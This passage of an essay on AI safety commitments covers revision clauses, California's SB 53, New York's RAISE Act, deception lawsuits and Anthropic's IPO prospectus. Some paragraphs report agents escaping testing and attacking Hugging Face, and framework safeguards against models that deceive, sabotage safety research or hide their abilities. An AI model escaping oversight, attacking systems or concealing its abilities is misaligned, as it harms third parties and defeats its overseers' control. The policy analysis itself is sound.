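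A customer can exploit a clause that releases a developer from its commitment when a competitor does less. Suppose a developer has promised eight weeks of testing unless a competitor releases a similar model after much less testing. A customer who wants delivery in five weeks then has a reason to wait for a competitor to do this, or to point out one that already has. The promise therefore gives the developer the least leverage when competition is strongest.

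The best argument for easy revision is that nobody yet knows how to write these promises well. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that mature research on AI risk could easily take decades. He wanted companies to publish rough commitments early and improve them repeatedly, as they do with their products. He suggested that critics focus less on lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they have listed.

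That is sensible advice for a field this young. A company locked into a bad test from 2023 might be less safe than one that was free to replace it. But a company may revise a promise because it has learned that the test was poor, or because the promise has become expensive, and it can describe both as learning from experience. People notice when a new version of a product is worse because they use it, but few would notice weaker wording in a safety policy.

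A revision clause could, for example, let a developer strengthen its safeguards at any time but require 60 days' notice and an outside opinion before it weakens them. The delay would give staff and customers time to object, and a customer in a hurry would gain nothing by asking for a quick amendment. The developer could still make changes that outside experts considered improvements.

### California's SB 53

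California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes a developer's published framework legally binding. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) described it as the first American law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

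These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds and safeguards they use, how they protect model weights and how they use outside assessors. The statute sets the topics but mostly leaves the content to the developer. A company could promise two weeks of testing or twelve, but it must then follow the framework it publishes.

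A developer must review its framework at least once a year and may amend it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation.

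Suppose the invented developer has written its eight weeks of testing into such a framework. The five-week contract is worth $8 million to it before any penalty. If it signs and ignores the framework, it risks a fine of up to $1 million for a single violation, which would still leave it at least $7 million ahead. If it amends the framework first, it owes no fine for shortening the tests, but it must publish the change and the reasons for it. The engineers and other customers would find out, and if their reaction cost the company $12 million, it would lose $4 million by signing.

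In this example, the law stops the deal mainly by informing people who can impose a much larger penalty. The companies that let their 2020 climate targets disappear had no comparable duty to explain the change. However, the developer has up to 30 days after the change to publish its explanation, and it may already have signed the contract by then.

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 depended on the meaning of a few words. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release (Fortune, 2026).

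OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report on the model, the company had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for high cyber risk alone.

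OpenAI published its explanation with the model whose release was in dispute, so nobody could have relied on it beforehand. This makes it less convincing than it would have been a year earlier, though it may still be what the company always meant. Without a law, OpenAI's own reading would have stood unless its audiences objected. Under SB 53, a judge could decide whether that reading was correct if the attorney general brought a case. He did sue OpenAI nine months later, but the claims described in news reports rested on other laws.

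New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and like that law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a serious incident within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million.

These penalties matter only if the state can find out what happened inside a company. Jenner & Block reported that California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws. Illinois has turned to audits. An auditor with access to the test records could confirm that a developer tested for eight weeks, but if the developer had promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor would have little to compare the records with.

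### Statements that mislead

Older consumer laws also cover what a company tells the public about safety, even outside a formal framework. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on one of them when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He alleged that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

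Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Any penalty for deception would be an audience cost, but even a developer that had promised nothing could face the nuisance claim if its agents attacked another company. A settlement that didn't separate the two claims would leave other developers unsure how much OpenAI had paid to settle the deception claim.

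Bonta wants a judge to order better monitoring and secure testing, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. He has referred to 80 known incidents, which would come to $200,000 at one violation each. If the court instead counted a million users who had each read a misleading assurance, the total would be $2.5 billion.

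PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida's earlier suit, filed on 1 June 2026, seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Its ten counts include four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The case is mostly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children.

Breaking a promise is not necessarily deceptive. If a developer sincerely planned eight weeks of testing in January and changed its mind in June, its January statement was honest. A court would normally look for evidence that managers never meant to keep the promise, or kept repeating it after abandoning it. "We test every model for eight weeks" is therefore riskier for a developer than "we intend to test every model for eight weeks", because the first can be false on the day the developer publishes it.

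Courts also dismiss claims over *puffery*, the legal term for statements too general for a reasonable person to rely on. A statement must be specific enough to be true or false, and buyers are expected to discount a company's praise of itself. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued the health insurer Cigna, which had advertised its integrity and its policies for complying with the law before regulators found serious failings. A federal appeals court held that the statements were too generic to support a fraud claim. Courts would probably treat "We take safety seriously" the same way, but they might not dismiss a claim over a promise of eight weeks.

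In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in a private Hawaii lawsuit explains that he wants OpenAI to pause in the state until it adopts measures it has itself called necessary. One is devoting 20% of its resources to alignment and safety research, as it had earlier committed to do. That figure is specific enough to check, but a public announcement is not usually a contract, because the public gives nothing in return for it. A member of the public who wants a court to enforce the commitment would therefore usually need some other legal ground.

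### What Anthropic told investors

Investors have stronger rights than the general public. They can sue over false or misleading statements that mattered to the value of their shares, and people who buy shares under a faulty prospectus generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A developer preparing to sell shares therefore has good reason to describe its safety promises cautiously.

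Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives its length as 335 pages. The company told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, but can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

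These warnings make it harder for investors to complain later that they expected perfect safety, but they don't protect a company that presents a known problem as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a shareholder suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had referred investors to general warnings about privacy failures after Google had discovered such a failure.

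Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government procurement and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff, Constantin reported. This risk was hardly speculative after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic said that failing to manage AI safety could damage its brand and business too, so it might also suffer for not living up to its public positions.

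An earlier draft revealed more about how safety promises conflict with sales. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and was unsure what return it would bring. Anthropic also told investors that new models drive its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Investors who bought shares on that description would have some reason to complain if Anthropic stopped releasing models while its rivals carried on, even though the description doesn't promise a release schedule.

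Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the final document as confirming that Anthropic would host outside evaluators but would not slow down alone. He also wrote that the founders would jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Public shareholders who disliked a safety policy could sell their shares but couldn't outvote the founders. This weakens investors' influence over the company, whether they want it to keep a safety promise or drop it.

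### Do enforceable promises shrink?

A company that must obey whatever it publishes has a reason to publish less. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary commitments would serve as prototypes for regulation, but a developer that expects its voluntary commitments to become legal duties might make more modest ones.

OpenAI's documents show how a company can limit its legal obligations without giving up its broader ambitions. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Its *Preparedness Framework* remained the basis for managing the most serious risks, including through practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing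 power.

A developer that puts its legal duties and voluntary promises in separate documents can try to keep the duties narrow and the promises broad. OpenAI did not give this as its reason for having two documents. An innocent reason is that regulators in California and Europe use particular definitions, and a document written for them is easier to check. The separation may not fully protect the company, since a false statement in the voluntary document could still mislead consumers.

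The timing of other changes suggests that companies weaken voluntary promises even without pressure from regulators, which counts against blaming the law. OpenAI added its rival-release clause in April 2025, and Anthropic had withdrawn its original promise about ASL-4 by then. Both changes came before SB 53 took effect. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons.

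The fines also seem too small to change what the largest developers are willing to promise. At the rate Anthropic reported in April 2026, it earned $1 million in less than 18 minutes. An investigation, a court order or the loss of a government contract would worry its managers more. Smaller developers that crossed the revenue threshold might be more cautious, because the same fine and legal fees would take a larger share of their income.

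SB 53 requires a large developer to address every topic on the law's list, but the developer can still answer vaguely. Developers would gain less from vague wording if a law also set a minimum requirement, such as eight weeks of testing or an equivalent examination by an approved laboratory. To set that minimum, legislators would have to know how much testing is enough, which the companies say they are still trying to find out.
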